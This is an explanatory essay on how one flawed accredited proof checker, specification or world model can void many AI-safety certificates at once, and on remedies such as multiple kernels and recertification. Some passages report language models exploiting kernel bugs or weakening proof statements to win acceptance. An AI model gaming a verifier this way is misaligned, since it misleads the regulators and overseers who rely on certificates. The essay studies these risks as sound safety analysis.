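# When an accredited proof checker, specification or world model is flawed: shared failure and recertification

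## How one flawed component reaches every system certified with it

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system does what its designers require. Engineers write the requirement and a description of the system and its surroundings in the same logical language, then write a proof that any system fitting that description meets the requirement. A program called a proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows the rules of the logic. For most of its history, the method has required a lot of expert work. It took experts years to prove that the code of seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of C, matches its specification for every input (Tolmach and Klaus, *The proof is in the spec*, 2026). Language models now write much of the proof text, which makes it feasible to verify far larger systems.

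Some AI safety researchers want proofs of this kind for AI systems, and a few proposals would make one a legal condition of running a system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, ideally based on collective deliberation about risk. A *verifier* supplies the guarantee, such as a proof or a bound on a probability, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The definition also requires the world model to cover every potential future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of including too much. Verifiers can include statistical methods, but where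 the guarantee is a formal proof, the proof checker is the part everyone has to trust.

A regulator could accredit a proof checker, specification or world model, which means approving it for use in many certifications. Every system certified with that component would depend on it, so an error in it would affect them all. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several systems or safeguards fail at once from one shared cause.

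### A robot arm and a marked zone

A factory arm, for example, might work beside a bench where people sometimes stand, and have to keep out of a marked zone around the bench. A neural network plans the arm's movements, and a simple controller measures the distance from the gripper to the zone and brakes the arm as soon as that distance falls to 25 centimetres.

In the world model, the arm moves at no more than 1 metre per second, and the brakes engage within 0.1 seconds, then slow the arm by at least 5 metres per second every second. The specification is that the gripper's distance from the zone always stays above zero. In the proof, the arm travels at most 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 metres before the brakes engage. While braking from speed *v* at a rate *b*, it travels *v*²/(2*b*), which is at most 1/10 = 0.1 metres. It therefore stops within 20 centimetres and stays at least 5 centimetres clear of the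 zone. The proof doesn't depend on the neural network, because the controller overrides it. Dalrymple and colleagues stress that the guarantee can hold even if nobody can interpret the AI system inside.

If an authority accredited one proof checker, it would accept any proof that checker passed, regardless of who wrote it or which machine it covered. If it accredited a specification, every robot-arm maker would prove the same formal statement about staying out of occupied zones. If it accredited a world model, they would all work from one description of brakes, delays, floors and people. With all three accredited, an assessor of a new arm would do little more than run the checker and confirm that the product on the factory floor is the one the proof describes.

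Sharing a component is attractive because it can save each manufacturer the cost of building its own. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, calls the checker and the model of the machine "one-time costs that amortize", while the proofs grow with the size of the code but need no human reader. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* makes a similar case for specifications. People define a generator of specifications once, and the number of verified tasks can then grow without more human oversight. The checker can also be very small. Dalrymple and colleagues compare finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, and checking it to confirming that the thing in hand is a needle. A few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough for the checking.

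### What the guarantee depends on

Now suppose the arm picks up a heavy casting, whose weight means the brakes slow it by only 2.5 metres per second each second. The braking distance doubles to 0.2 metres, the total becomes 0.3 metres, and the gripper ends up 5 centimetres inside the zone. The proof contains no mistake, but it assumes stronger braking than the arm can achieve with this load.

The specification can fail even when the brakes work. If the gripper holds a pipe 40 centimetres long, the pipe can sweep across the bench while the gripper stays outside the line, so the formal statement remains true. A bug in the checker could let through a proof that omits the braking delay. That proof would put the stopping distance at 10 centimetres when the arm actually needs 20, and so would certify a controller that starts to brake 15 centimetres from the line.

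Tolmach and Klaus point out that no checker can establish whether the model represents the real implementation or whether the specification expresses what people want. The full guarantee is that if the checker is sound, the specification matches what its writers meant, and the world model covers what actually happens, then the probability of harm is at most ε, the residual risk that the proof itself allows. This risk is zero for the arm but might be one in a billion for a system with random elements.

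The conditional turns into a bound with very little work. When all three conditions hold, the theorem applies and harm has probability at most ε. Any other harm requires at least one condition to fail, and the probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. So:

P(harm) ≤ P(checker wrong) + P(specification wrong) + P(model wrong) + ε

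The inequality holds whether or not the errors are independent. Some invented numbers show how it behaves. Let the chance that the checker passed a bad proof be 0.0001, the chance of a relevant error in the specification 0.01, the chance that the world leaves the model 0.02, and ε one in a billion. The total is 0.030100001, or about 3%. Making the proof a thousand times stronger, so that ε falls to one in a trillion, changes the ninth decimal place. A perfect checker would bring the total down to 3.00%. Halving the chance of a model error brings it to 2.01%. The largest term sets the size of the sum, and in this example more effort on the proof buys almost nothing. (All of these are ceilings. Someone has to be leaning over the bench when the heavy casting arrives before anybody gets hurt.)

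The model term also tends to grow with time. In a simple case given by Dalrymple and colleagues, the world model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step, so a proof that covers *n* steps justifies a confidence of at least (1 − δ)ⁿ that the specification will hold in reality. An arm that makes one decision a second takes 28,800 steps in an eight-hour shift. With δ at one in a million, the justified confidence is about 97% for one shift and below 0.1% for 250 shifts. The arm may well run for years without trouble, but the proof would give little reason to expect that.

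The same applies to world models. Dalrymple and colleagues answer critics of these models by observing that every strategy for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world that may be mistaken, and that in a world model these beliefs are at least written down. That seems right, but it also means that when an authority accredits the model, every certificate based on it inherits the same assumptions and omissions.

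### Why a soundness bug is total in principle

The braking error matters only to arms that lift heavy loads. A soundness bug, an error that makes a checker accept something false, has no such limit, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction.

If the checker has accepted both a statement A and its negation, not-A, any statement B can be derived in two steps. First, "A or B" follows from A, since an "or" statement is true when at least one side is true. Then not-A rules out the left side, so B must hold. B could be "this arm never enters the zone", even if a random number generator controls the arm.

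Proof assistants, the programs in which people write and check formal proofs, have this principle built in. Two of the most widely used, Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), each have a statement called False, which has no legitimate proof, and a rule that turns a proof of False into a proof of any other statement. Anyone who finds a bug that yields False can therefore certify any system in a line or two. The same thing happens in ordinary arithmetic. If the checker accepts 0 = 1, multiplying both sides by any number shows that every number equals zero, including the arm's stopping distance. This is why designers of proof assistants take so much care over the kernel, the small core that must accept every proof, though real checkers have still had bugs that yield False.

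A perfect kernel gives no protection if the assumptions are contradictory. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from FaithformBench, a 2026 test of programs that translate ordinary mathematics into Lean. The input was a deliberately wrong step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45). The translating program declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the hypothesis is impossible, and Lean will correctly prove from it that 3ˣ⁺² equals 51 or any other number.

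The same could happen on a larger scale to an accredited world model. Suppose one clause stated that no arm weighs more than 200 kilograms, but a table elsewhere in the model listed an arm weighing 250. Because of this contradiction, every controller would pass, good or bad, even if the checker had no bugs.

### A void certificate and an unsafe machine

Suppose a researcher publishes a proof of False that the accredited checker accepts. Before then, the authority could conclude that a theorem was true because the checker had accepted its proof. Acceptance no longer separates valid proofs from invalid ones, so the authority loses its reason to rely on any certificate the checker ever passed.

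Discovering the flaw does not change the arms. A controller that brakes at 25 centimetres still stops its arm 5 centimetres short of the zone, unless the arm is carrying a heavy casting. The certification no longer justifies believing that the systems are safe, but most of them are probably as safe as they were the day before.

Most of the proofs will probably survive too, because a soundness bug usually takes an unusual combination of features to trigger, and the stopping-distance argument uses ordinary algebra. Once the developers have fixed the checker, the authority can rerun the old proofs, and nearly all honest ones should pass. Proofs found by AI may be an exception. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, reports that people now discuss new Lean proofs with the possibility in mind that a language model has exploited a kernel bug. Tolmach and Klaus add that an AI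 agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement it is proving. A search that tries many routes to acceptance can find an invalid one without any fraud.

Rerunning old proofs does not correct an error in the specification or the world model. If the authority corrects the braking figure from 5 to 2.5, the existing proofs will still pass, but they assume the old figure, so each maker needs a new proof. A maker whose controller brakes at 35 centimetres can supply one, since 30 is now enough, but the maker whose controller brakes at 25 has to change the machine because no proof is possible.

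Sharing a component, then, changes how likely certificates are to become invalid together. For example, 200 systems could be certified in two ways. In the first, each system has its own component, and each component independently has a 1% chance of a flaw that voids that system's certificate. In the second, all 200 systems share one component, which has a 1% chance of a flaw that voids all 200 certificates.

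| | 200 separate components | One shared component |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of void certificates | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that no certificate is void | 13% | 99% |
| Chance that more than ten are void | under 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| Chance that all 200 are void | 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰ | 1% |

The average number of void certificates is the same under both arrangements. So is the bound on harm for any single arm, which includes the same 1% either way, so an owner of one arm has no reason to care which arrangement the regulator chose. The choice matters to the regulator because it is responsible for all the arms. With separate components, it should expect a couple of void certificates and can deal with them one at a time. With a shared component, it will most likely have none, but there is a 1% chance that every certificate is void, which might mean stopping every arm in the country or letting them all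 run without a valid guarantee.

Suppose one in twenty systems with a void certificate is actually unsafe. The expected number of unsafe systems is then 0.1 under both arrangements. But if the shared component is flawed, about ten of the 200 arms are dangerous, and nobody knows which ones until someone reassesses the arms.

This example depends on two assumptions that may not hold. A component that everyone uses may get more scrutiny and so have less than a 1% chance of a flaw, and components written by different teams may not fail independently.

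### 123 libraries on one toolchain

This kind of dependence can form without any action by a regulator. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The work started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to try to make it crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic restated what those tests check for as formal properties of compiled programs. Claude then wrote proofs for 239 entry points, and the whole effort took a few weeks.

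The checker is Rocq's kernel. The specification is that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. The world model describes a RISC-V processor (RISC-V is an open design for processor instructions) running a single-threaded program under Linux with a fixed memory budget. The proofs are too long for a person to read. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts them at about 180 million lines, while Keles mentions a billion.

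A soundness bug in Rocq's kernel would remove the justification for all 239 results at once. An error in the model of one processor instruction would affect only the programs that execute that instruction, but if the instruction is common, that could be all of them. Keles counts the descriptions of the machine and of Linux among the parts that still need separate validation. The bugs that Claude found and patched along the way, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat, would stay fixed even if the kernel turned out to be flawed.

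Most of the limits that Anthropic and Theorem state for the work concern the world model. Leip cites their acknowledgement that most users run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and load glibc, the usual C library on Linux, dynamically. The proofs cover RISC-V programs with a smaller C library, musl, built in. OpenNET lists multithreading, dynamic linking and abnormal hardware behaviour as outside the guarantee, and EconoTimes notes that the libraries may have other bugs beyond the stated entry points and conditions. The third condition of the guarantee is therefore already known to fail for most users, because their machine is not the one in the model. The proofs remain good evidence about the source code, but they do not certify the program that those users run.

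Leip's own project tries to close part of this gap with a model of x86 programs that include glibc, but it adds new assumptions. The published theorem covers one specific processor, assumes that Linux never refuses certain memory requests, and allows the program to crash during glibc's start-up, before the main part of the program begins.

That model is written in Lean, as is much other work. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) verified security properties of the Signal messaging protocol's reference code. Its proofs run to about 6.5 million lines of Lean and rely on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor semantics. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) used Lean to validate the answers to 22,028,942 questions about whether one algebraic law implies another. These projects share no authors or subject matter,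 but a soundness bug in Lean's kernel would require all of them to recheck their proofs.

Outsiders could do some of that rerunning. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic is publishing its proofs for the targets that needed no code changes, along with previously unreleased trusted components, and has invited independent verification.

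## Four views on how to guard against a shared flaw

A regulator with a limited budget could spend it on making one checker as good as possible, maintaining several checkers, improving specifications and world models, or preparing to withdraw approval when something fails. Each option has experienced defenders, many of whom build proof assistants. They disagree mainly about which component is most likely to fail and how much anyone can do after it does.

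### Trust one small kernel and repair it quickly

A proof assistant is a big program that searches for proofs, simplifies formulas, manages libraries and displays results, and some of its code will contain mistakes. Designers therefore arrange the program so that most of it can be wrong without letting a false theorem through. John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, says in his slides *HOL Light* that a prover becomes far more reliable if its correctness depends only on a small amount of code.

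*The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) compares two ways of doing this. Lawrence Paulson, the Cambridge computer scientist who created Isabelle, favours the one that Robin Milner devised in the 1970s for a prover called LCF. Milner's first version ran on a computer that could address little more than a megabyte of memory, and stored proofs soon filled it. For the next version, he decided to keep only the theorems and discard the proof steps. He then needed another way to ensure that every stored theorem had been proved.

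Milner relied on the type system of ML, a programming language he designed for the purpose. A type is a category of data, such as number or text, and the ML compiler rejects any program that uses one type where another is required. Milner added a type called *thm*, for theorem. The only way to obtain a *thm* is to call a function inside the kernel, and each of those functions is an axiom or a rule of inference. One of them takes the theorem "if A then B" and the theorem "A" and returns the theorem "B". A badly written search procedure may crash, run forever or prove something useless, but it can't turn a false statement into a *thm*. *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)* (Paulson, 2012) quotes the 1979 preface to Edinburgh LCF: whatever procedures people define, "all values of type thm must be theorems".

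The de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, requires a proof assistant to keep the proof that Milner's approach discards. The assistant writes out the entire proof in the elementary steps of the logic, as a *proof object* that a small separate program can check. This differs from the script that a person or a language model writes, which might only tell the prover to simplify and then try arithmetic. Someone who completely distrusts the author of a proof can write their own checker, and then has to trust only that program and the logic. Rocq and Lean work this way, while Isabelle and HOL Light follow Milner.

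Under Milner's design, the maker of a robot arm would submit a script, which the authority would run in its own accredited prover. Under de Bruijn's, the maker would submit a file of elementary steps, which the authority could run through any checker it chose. Both designs concentrate trust in a small piece of code. Harrison's *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* puts HOL Light's kernel at around 400 lines, few enough for one person to study closely.

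Paulson's main argument for a single kernel is its track record. In January 2012 Matthias Schmalz asked the Isabelle mailing list whether any prover gave stronger guarantees than Isabelle, and whether anyone had evidence that the difference mattered in practice. Paulson replied, "I have never seen a piece of work spoilt by soundness bugs". That is one person's experience, though a long one, and it would not include false theorems that nobody noticed. Still, if soundness bugs often ruined real projects, Paulson, who created Isabelle, should have heard of some.

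He returned to the subject after a bug in Lean became news. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published what looked like a complete Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly applying a simple rule brings every positive whole number to 1. Kumar had made the disproof with AI assistance, and it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. It also passed a slightly out-of-date copy of nanoda, a separately written checker for Lean.

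Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts the value of stored proofs, or proof objects. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a prover's kernel. He compares keeping proof objects to towing a spare car that turns out not to start either when the first one breaks down. He also suspects that keeping them causes the failures they are meant to guard against, because only systems with proof objects seem to need to put everything into the kernel. If he is right, a regulator that required proof objects so that proofs could be checked independently would also be choosing a larger kernel, with more room for bugs.

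The other argument for this view is that flaws can be repaired quickly. Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that Kumar published the false proof on 25 July. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported it, and the developers pushed a fix an hour later. Because the kernel is open, outsiders could find the fault and reviewers could examine the correction. An authority that accredits one kernel also has only one program to patch and one set of proofs to rerun.

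### Require several independent checkers

Defenders of multiple checkers can accept nearly all of this and still object that the record comes from decades when the people who ran proof assistants wanted true theorems, so a kernel had to withstand only honest mistakes. Mark Adams, who developed the prover HOL Zero, warned in the exchange that Schmalz started that this would change once proof became a business. Clients would outsource proofs, and commercial pressure would tempt some contractors to exploit soundness bugs. Adams added that he could prove False in HOL Light with about five lines of ML and leave no trace in the prover's state, even though Harrison had proved the logic of its kernel consistent. Systems like HOL Light run the user's code in the same program as the kernel, so a hostile user can try to bypass the kernel.

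AI has brought about a version of this sooner than outsourcing did. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how Lean's developers had long recommended exporting important proofs to several outside checkers, in the hope that a bug in one would be absent from the others. Breitner, who works on Lean, says this worked well for years, with very few relevant bugs. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, though he has not yet seen an agent exploit one to avoid writing a proof without being asked. A regulator would still have to plan for such exploits, because a company that wants a certificate has a motive to ask an agent to use one.

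In March of the same year, de Moura argued that a stored proof is a certificate that can be checked independently, the claim that Paulson disputes. De Moura created both Lean and Z3, a widely used SMT solver, and comparing them shows what a certificate adds. An SMT solver decides automatically whether a formula can be satisfied, using a large body of intricate code, and anyone who trusts its answer alone relies on all of that code. A Lean proof comes with a record of its steps, so someone who doubts Lean can check the record with a program written by a different author in a different language.

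After the Collatz episode, some people suggested restricting metaprogramming, the feature that lets users write programs that build Lean proofs, because the attack had depended on it. De Moura rejected the idea because an attacker could still write the compiled proof files directly or alter the computer's memory. Safety therefore can't depend on an untrusted part of the system to block bad proofs. The kernel has to run in its own process and reject bad input from any source. He counts this separation among the main advantages of stored proofs, and it addresses the weakness that Adams demonstrated in HOL Light.

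He also draws a different lesson from the episode than Paulson does. The false proof got through because it combined two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. Nanoda's author had already fixed the one in nanoda, so anyone running the current version would have caught the false proof. An AI specialised in cybersecurity then found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. De Moura reported this two days after Paulson wrote that he knew of no such case. These bugs were found by a deliberate search, not through false proofs that somebody had relied on, but they do show a second checker catching the first one's mistakes, as its defenders say it should.

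A regulator can also learn from disagreement between two checkers. According to slides from Lean (2026), disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. A false acceptance by a single checker looks exactly like a true one. If a second checker gives a different verdict on the same file, the authority knows that at least one of them needs attention, perhaps before anybody has built a machine that relies on the result.

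Dalrymple and colleagues give the standard calculation for redundant parts. If two parts each fail at a rate of at most 1/*n*, and they fail independently, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/*n*². Two such checkers that each pass one bad proof in a thousand would both pass the same bad proof only once in a million.

That calculation suits honest mistakes, where the same proof would have to trigger both bugs by accident. An attacker can deliberately write one proof that triggers both, as Kumar did, and the relevant chance is then that of both checkers having an exploitable bug at the same time. Suppose an attacker knows of such a bug in each checker on 10% of days. A single checker is then open to attack for about 36 days a year, two together for about 4 days, and three for less than half a day. These figures are invented and still assume independence. Adding checkers still helps, but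 each one reduces the exposure by a factor of ten, not a thousand.

Lean's developers have acted on the argument. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with four kernels besides the official one, including one with a machine-checked proof of consistency, and that a single command runs a proof through all of them. An authority that required this would need a rule for when the kernels disagree, because a kernel can reject a good proof if it is too strict or runs out of memory. If each of the five wrongly rejected 1% of good proofs, independently of the others, requiring all five to accept would reject 4.9% of good proofs. That may be acceptable, since wrongly rejecting a proof causes some delay, whereas wrongly accepting one can put an unsafe machine next to a person.

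### Worry first about the specification and the world model

Paulson told Schmalz that he had never seen soundness bugs spoil a piece of work, but that he had seen many pieces ruined by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. On this view, a second checker rechecks the part that was probably right already. If the accredited world model overstates the braking power of a robot arm, every checker will confirm the same wrong stopping distance.

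Paulson thinks the risk is lower in mathematics, where textbooks supply most of the definitions, and much higher where people formalise something in the world. He says computer security researchers have often formalised protocols in a dubious way that favours the result they want, whether they hope to prove a protocol correct or to announce an attack on it. A manufacturer that helps to write an accredited specification would have a similar interest in the outcome.

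Even mathematicians get statements wrong. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has done much to promote Lean, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his Xena blog. Two lines of Lean appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, though Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

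People would notice this slip quickly, because nobody could prove the false statement with a sound checker. Errors escape notice when they make a statement too easy to prove. When OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, about 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and Buzzard reports that in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code could easily have assumed so. The equivalent error for safety is a statement about the gripper that leaves out the pipe it is holding.

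Another problem is that no description of a physical system is complete. The software engineer Michael Jackson calls the formalisation of the non-formal world "inevitably imperfect". In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) agrees that all models contain simplifying assumptions. He adds that because verification is expensive, people sometimes assume that the less critical functions are fine. He doesn't think this makes proofs worthless. The philosopher James Fetzer had argued that mathematical proof can't establish how a physical machine will behave, and Paulson answers that this is an objection only to people who would give up testing altogether.

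The longest published attack of this kind on proofs for AI safety is *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024). It starts with the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the onboard programs would not fail because of their own bugs. The tool did not prove that the landing would succeed or that the computer would not short-circuit. About half of Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounted for roughly 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

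He then argues that the threats people most want AI safety proofs for are far harder to model than a spacecraft. Proving that a new DNA sequence can't harm anyone would require predicting its effects on a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes of simulated time for a single minimal cell, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Even a good simulator would need accurate starting data, and a map that Google's researchers made of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

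Dickson expected AI to help with writing proofs, but he doubted that it would help much with modelling and specification before superintelligence arrived, which he thought would be too late. AI proof-writing has since advanced enough for Claude to verify 123 libraries. But the processor in that project's world model is an artificial object with a published design, so the project provides little evidence about whether AI can produce adequate models of people or cells.

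Dickson's last objection is that a proof may not apply to the product delivered. If a DNA synthesizer arrives with a valid proof that it can't make anything dangerous, the buyer still has to establish that it is the machine described in the proof, with the same circuits and no hidden backdoor. With a chatbot on a distant server, the customer can't inspect anything. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would need intensive and continuous physical inspection.

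Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated several of these points. Their general defence of world models, that these at least put the assumptions in writing, applies to Dickson's argument as a whole. They also say that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee gets weaker where knowledge is poor. Where people are too complicated to predict, the model can list a range of things they might do, and the proof must hold for all of them. The same method would have helped with the robot arm. If the model had specified only that braking lies between 2.5 and 5 metres per second squared, makers would have had to plan for 2.5, and no arm that began braking at 25 centimetres could have passed.

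Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and that if an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This reply is weaker, because the AI might make its predictions with a neural network that no human can read, and an authority can't audit a model it can't read. They accept that accuracy and interpretability may conflict when modelling human behaviour.

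They point out that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do, so the difficulty of writing specifications isn't unique to theirs. They expect AI to help by proposing specifications, criticising them, and finding cases where two candidates give different answers. A commenter on Dickson's essay added that Dickson had criticised a harder task than the one proposed, which was to build synthesizers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. The paper lists this narrower task among the easy early applications, but elsewhere it also describes an AI that would bound the risk of any given sequence.

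The narrow version is much easier to prove, but an accredited list of forbidden pathogens would be a shared component like any other. Every synthesizer certified against the list would be free to make any pathogen missing from it. A narrow specification may therefore have omissions, which an expert can look for, whereas a broad one relies on approximations that may be very hard to check.

Other critics want more modest claims about verification rather than less of it. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) begins by saying that he likes formal verification and values a mix of approaches, but has seen many papers that substantially overclaim.

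### Plan to withdraw and restore approval

People who hold the fourth view assume that something an authority has approved will eventually turn out to be defective, and ask what happens once the defect is found. They don't need to predict which component will fail. Aviation regulators, for example, can order owners to correct an unsafe condition in an aircraft type that the regulators approved years earlier, and security certification has procedures for extending a certificate to a repaired product.

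An authority approves a component on the evidence available that day. The component then stays in use for years, in more products and stranger conditions than anyone tested, while the evidence keeps improving. If withdrawing approval is impossible or ruinously expensive, the authority will be tempted to explain new evidence away. If it can withdraw approval in a limited way and restore it soon, it is freer to admit a flaw and to approve useful systems before every doubt is resolved.

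Dalrymple and colleagues include some of this in their proposal. They suggest monitoring an AI system while it runs for signs that the world model is inaccurate. For the arm, a sensor could measure how quickly the gripper actually slows down, and its readings would show that the braking figure was wrong when the arm moved its first heavy casting. The system could then be switched off automatically, without waiting for an accident report or a ruling.

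Switching off some systems is itself dangerous. Their example is a self-driving car, whose controller nobody should disable at speed. Such a system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state, and for autonomous vehicles they propose one with a smaller specification and a world model that assumes less. This gives the authority an option between full approval and a ban, since a car that has lost its main guarantee might still be able to pull over under a simpler one. The backup helps only if it doesn't share the flaw. If the same faulty checker passed both proofs, the authority would lose both guarantees at once.

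They also suggest approving a system for a fixed period. When the period ends, the system shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Regular expiry makes renewal routine, so an authority would already have the staff, records and computers to reassess many systems when a serious flaw appeared. It also shortens the time each proof has to cover, which makes the proof easier.

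If a flaw voids every certificate until the authority restores them, the number of days a year without a valid guarantee is roughly the number of flaws discovered that year times the days each restoration takes. With two flaws a year and 90 days to recover from each, certificates are void for 180 days, or about half the year. If each recovery takes 3 days instead, they are void for 6. Halving the number of flaws has the same effect as halving the recovery time, so a regulator should do whichever is cheaper.

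The formula leaves out the time before anybody discovers the flaw, when this approach is weakest. A regulator can withdraw a certificate only after someone notices a reason to do so. If the first sign of a flaw is a bruised arm or a dented car, the regulator can learn from it and prevent further harm, but a recall comes too late if the first sign is an escaped pathogen or a powerful AI system that people can no longer control. For those cases, a regulator has to rely on getting the components right beforehand or on monitoring that gives a warning before the harm.

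The Lean episode also shows that fixing a checker doesn't fix the copies already in use. The fault in nanoda had been fixed a week before Gopinathan's report, yet Kumar's proof still passed a copy that predated the fix. De Moura advised people who rely on a second checker to use current versions of both. The Lean team took an hour to publish a correction, but an authority would also have to get it to every user and identify the certificates that came from the old version.

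### Where the views are compatible and what divides them

These views can be combined. Paulson calls soundness vital but says in the same message that other errors do more damage. Lean combines a relatively small kernel with several outside checkers and quick repairs. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, and Hatfield-Dodds, who criticises much of the literature, also wants a mix of methods.

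Some combinations interfere with each other. If a prover discards its proofs, as Milner's did, a second checker has nothing to check unless someone arranges to record them. An authority that requires five checkers must keep five programs up to date, and a recall becomes more complicated if different certificates rely on different sets of checkers. Money and expert attention are also limited, so a logician who spends a year on a sixth kernel can't spend that year on the braking model.

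How a regulator should divide its effort depends on four questions, the first of which is how often checkers fail. If a well-made kernel accepts a false proof once in several decades of heavy use, one kernel may be enough, and most of the budget should go elsewhere. If AI can find a new flaw in it every month, one kernel is a poor basis for a national system of certificates, however quickly its developers repair it.

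The benefit of a second checker shrinks quickly as shared errors become more common. Adams warned Schmalz's correspondents that if two provers display formulas in the same misleading way, neither will reveal the problem. If two checkers each pass one in a thousand bad proofs, and one in twenty of those failures is common to both, then both will pass about 51 in a million bad proofs, compared with one in a million if their failures were independent.

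Another question is whether people can catch errors in specifications and world models before relying on them. A kernel can be judged against the rules of its logic, and an outsider can show that it breaks them by producing a proof of False. But no single test can show whether a specification matches what people want or whether a world model matches the world. If careful review, testing and monitoring find most of the serious errors, accreditation could make shared models better than anything a single manufacturer would write. If they don't, accreditation spreads the errors more widely and gives them official backing.

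The final question is whether an authority can withdraw guarantees and restore them in time. If a checker is faulty, restoring them might take little more than a patch and a few days of computing. But if a world model is faulty, some makers would have to write new proofs and others rebuild their machines, while their customers waited or carried on without a valid certificate.

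## How often automatic solvers and certificate checkers accept false claims

Researchers have spent years trying to make SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers give wrong answers, so there is a large public record of their failures. An SMT solver takes a formula with unknowns and a "theory" that supplies the rules for a kind of data, such as real numbers or text strings. It returns *sat* if some choice of values makes the formula true and *unsat* if no choice does. It may also stop without an answer.

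An engineer checking the robot arm would ask the solver for a counterexample: a speed *v* of at most 1, a delay *t* of at most 0.1 and a braking rate *b* of at least 5 for which the stopping distance, *vt* + *v*²/(2*b*), is at least 0.25, the distance at which the controller brakes. The stopping distance never exceeds 0.2, so the right answer is unsat, which proves that the arm stops in time. If *b* could be as low as 2.5, the right answer would be sat, with *v* = 1, *t* = 0.1 and *b* = 2.5 as a counterexample.

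A wrong sat answer mostly wastes time. The solver can usually supply the values it found, and anyone can put them into the formula and see that they don't work. A wrong unsat answer is more dangerous because there are no values to try. The engineer's tool reports that no counterexample exists, and an unsafe arm passes. Any other tool that sends the same formula to that solver will get the same false proof. *Solidifying Modern SMT Solvers* (Winterer, 2024) lists industrial tools that depend on SMT solvers, including Amazon's Zelkova for cloud access policies and Microsoft's SecGuru for network policies.

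### How to test a solver without knowing the answer

Most of the known errors were found by fuzzing, which means testing a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. Wrong answers are harder to notice than crashes, because a formula complicated enough to confuse a solver is usually too complicated for a person to solve. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London who moved from formal methods to fuzzing, describes this "oracle problem" as the intellectual link between the two fields. Testers need some mathematical insight to recognise a wrong answer.

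Differential testing looks for disagreement between solvers, as Lean's developers do with their several kernels. If one solver returns sat and another unsat for the same formula, substituting the values from the sat answer into the formula often shows which solver is wrong. The method misses any error that both solvers make.

Semantic fusion needs only one solver. Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, start with two formulas whose status they already know and combine them in a way that preserves it. Their simplest example uses these two satisfiable formulas:

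- *x* > 0 and *x* > 1
- *y* < 0 and *y* < 1

They introduce a new unknown, *z*, to stand for *x* + *y*. Then *x* equals *z* − *y* and *y* equals *z* − *x*, so they can replace some occurrences of *x* and *y* with these expressions. One possible result is:

*x* > 0 and *z* − *y* > 1 and *z* − *x* < 0 and *y* < 1

The new formula looks different, but any solutions to the two old formulas also solve it. For example, *x* = 2 solves the first and *y* = −1 solves the second, so *z* is 1. The four conditions become 2 > 0, 2 > 1, −1 < 0 and −1 < 1, which are all true, so a solver that returns unsat has a soundness bug.

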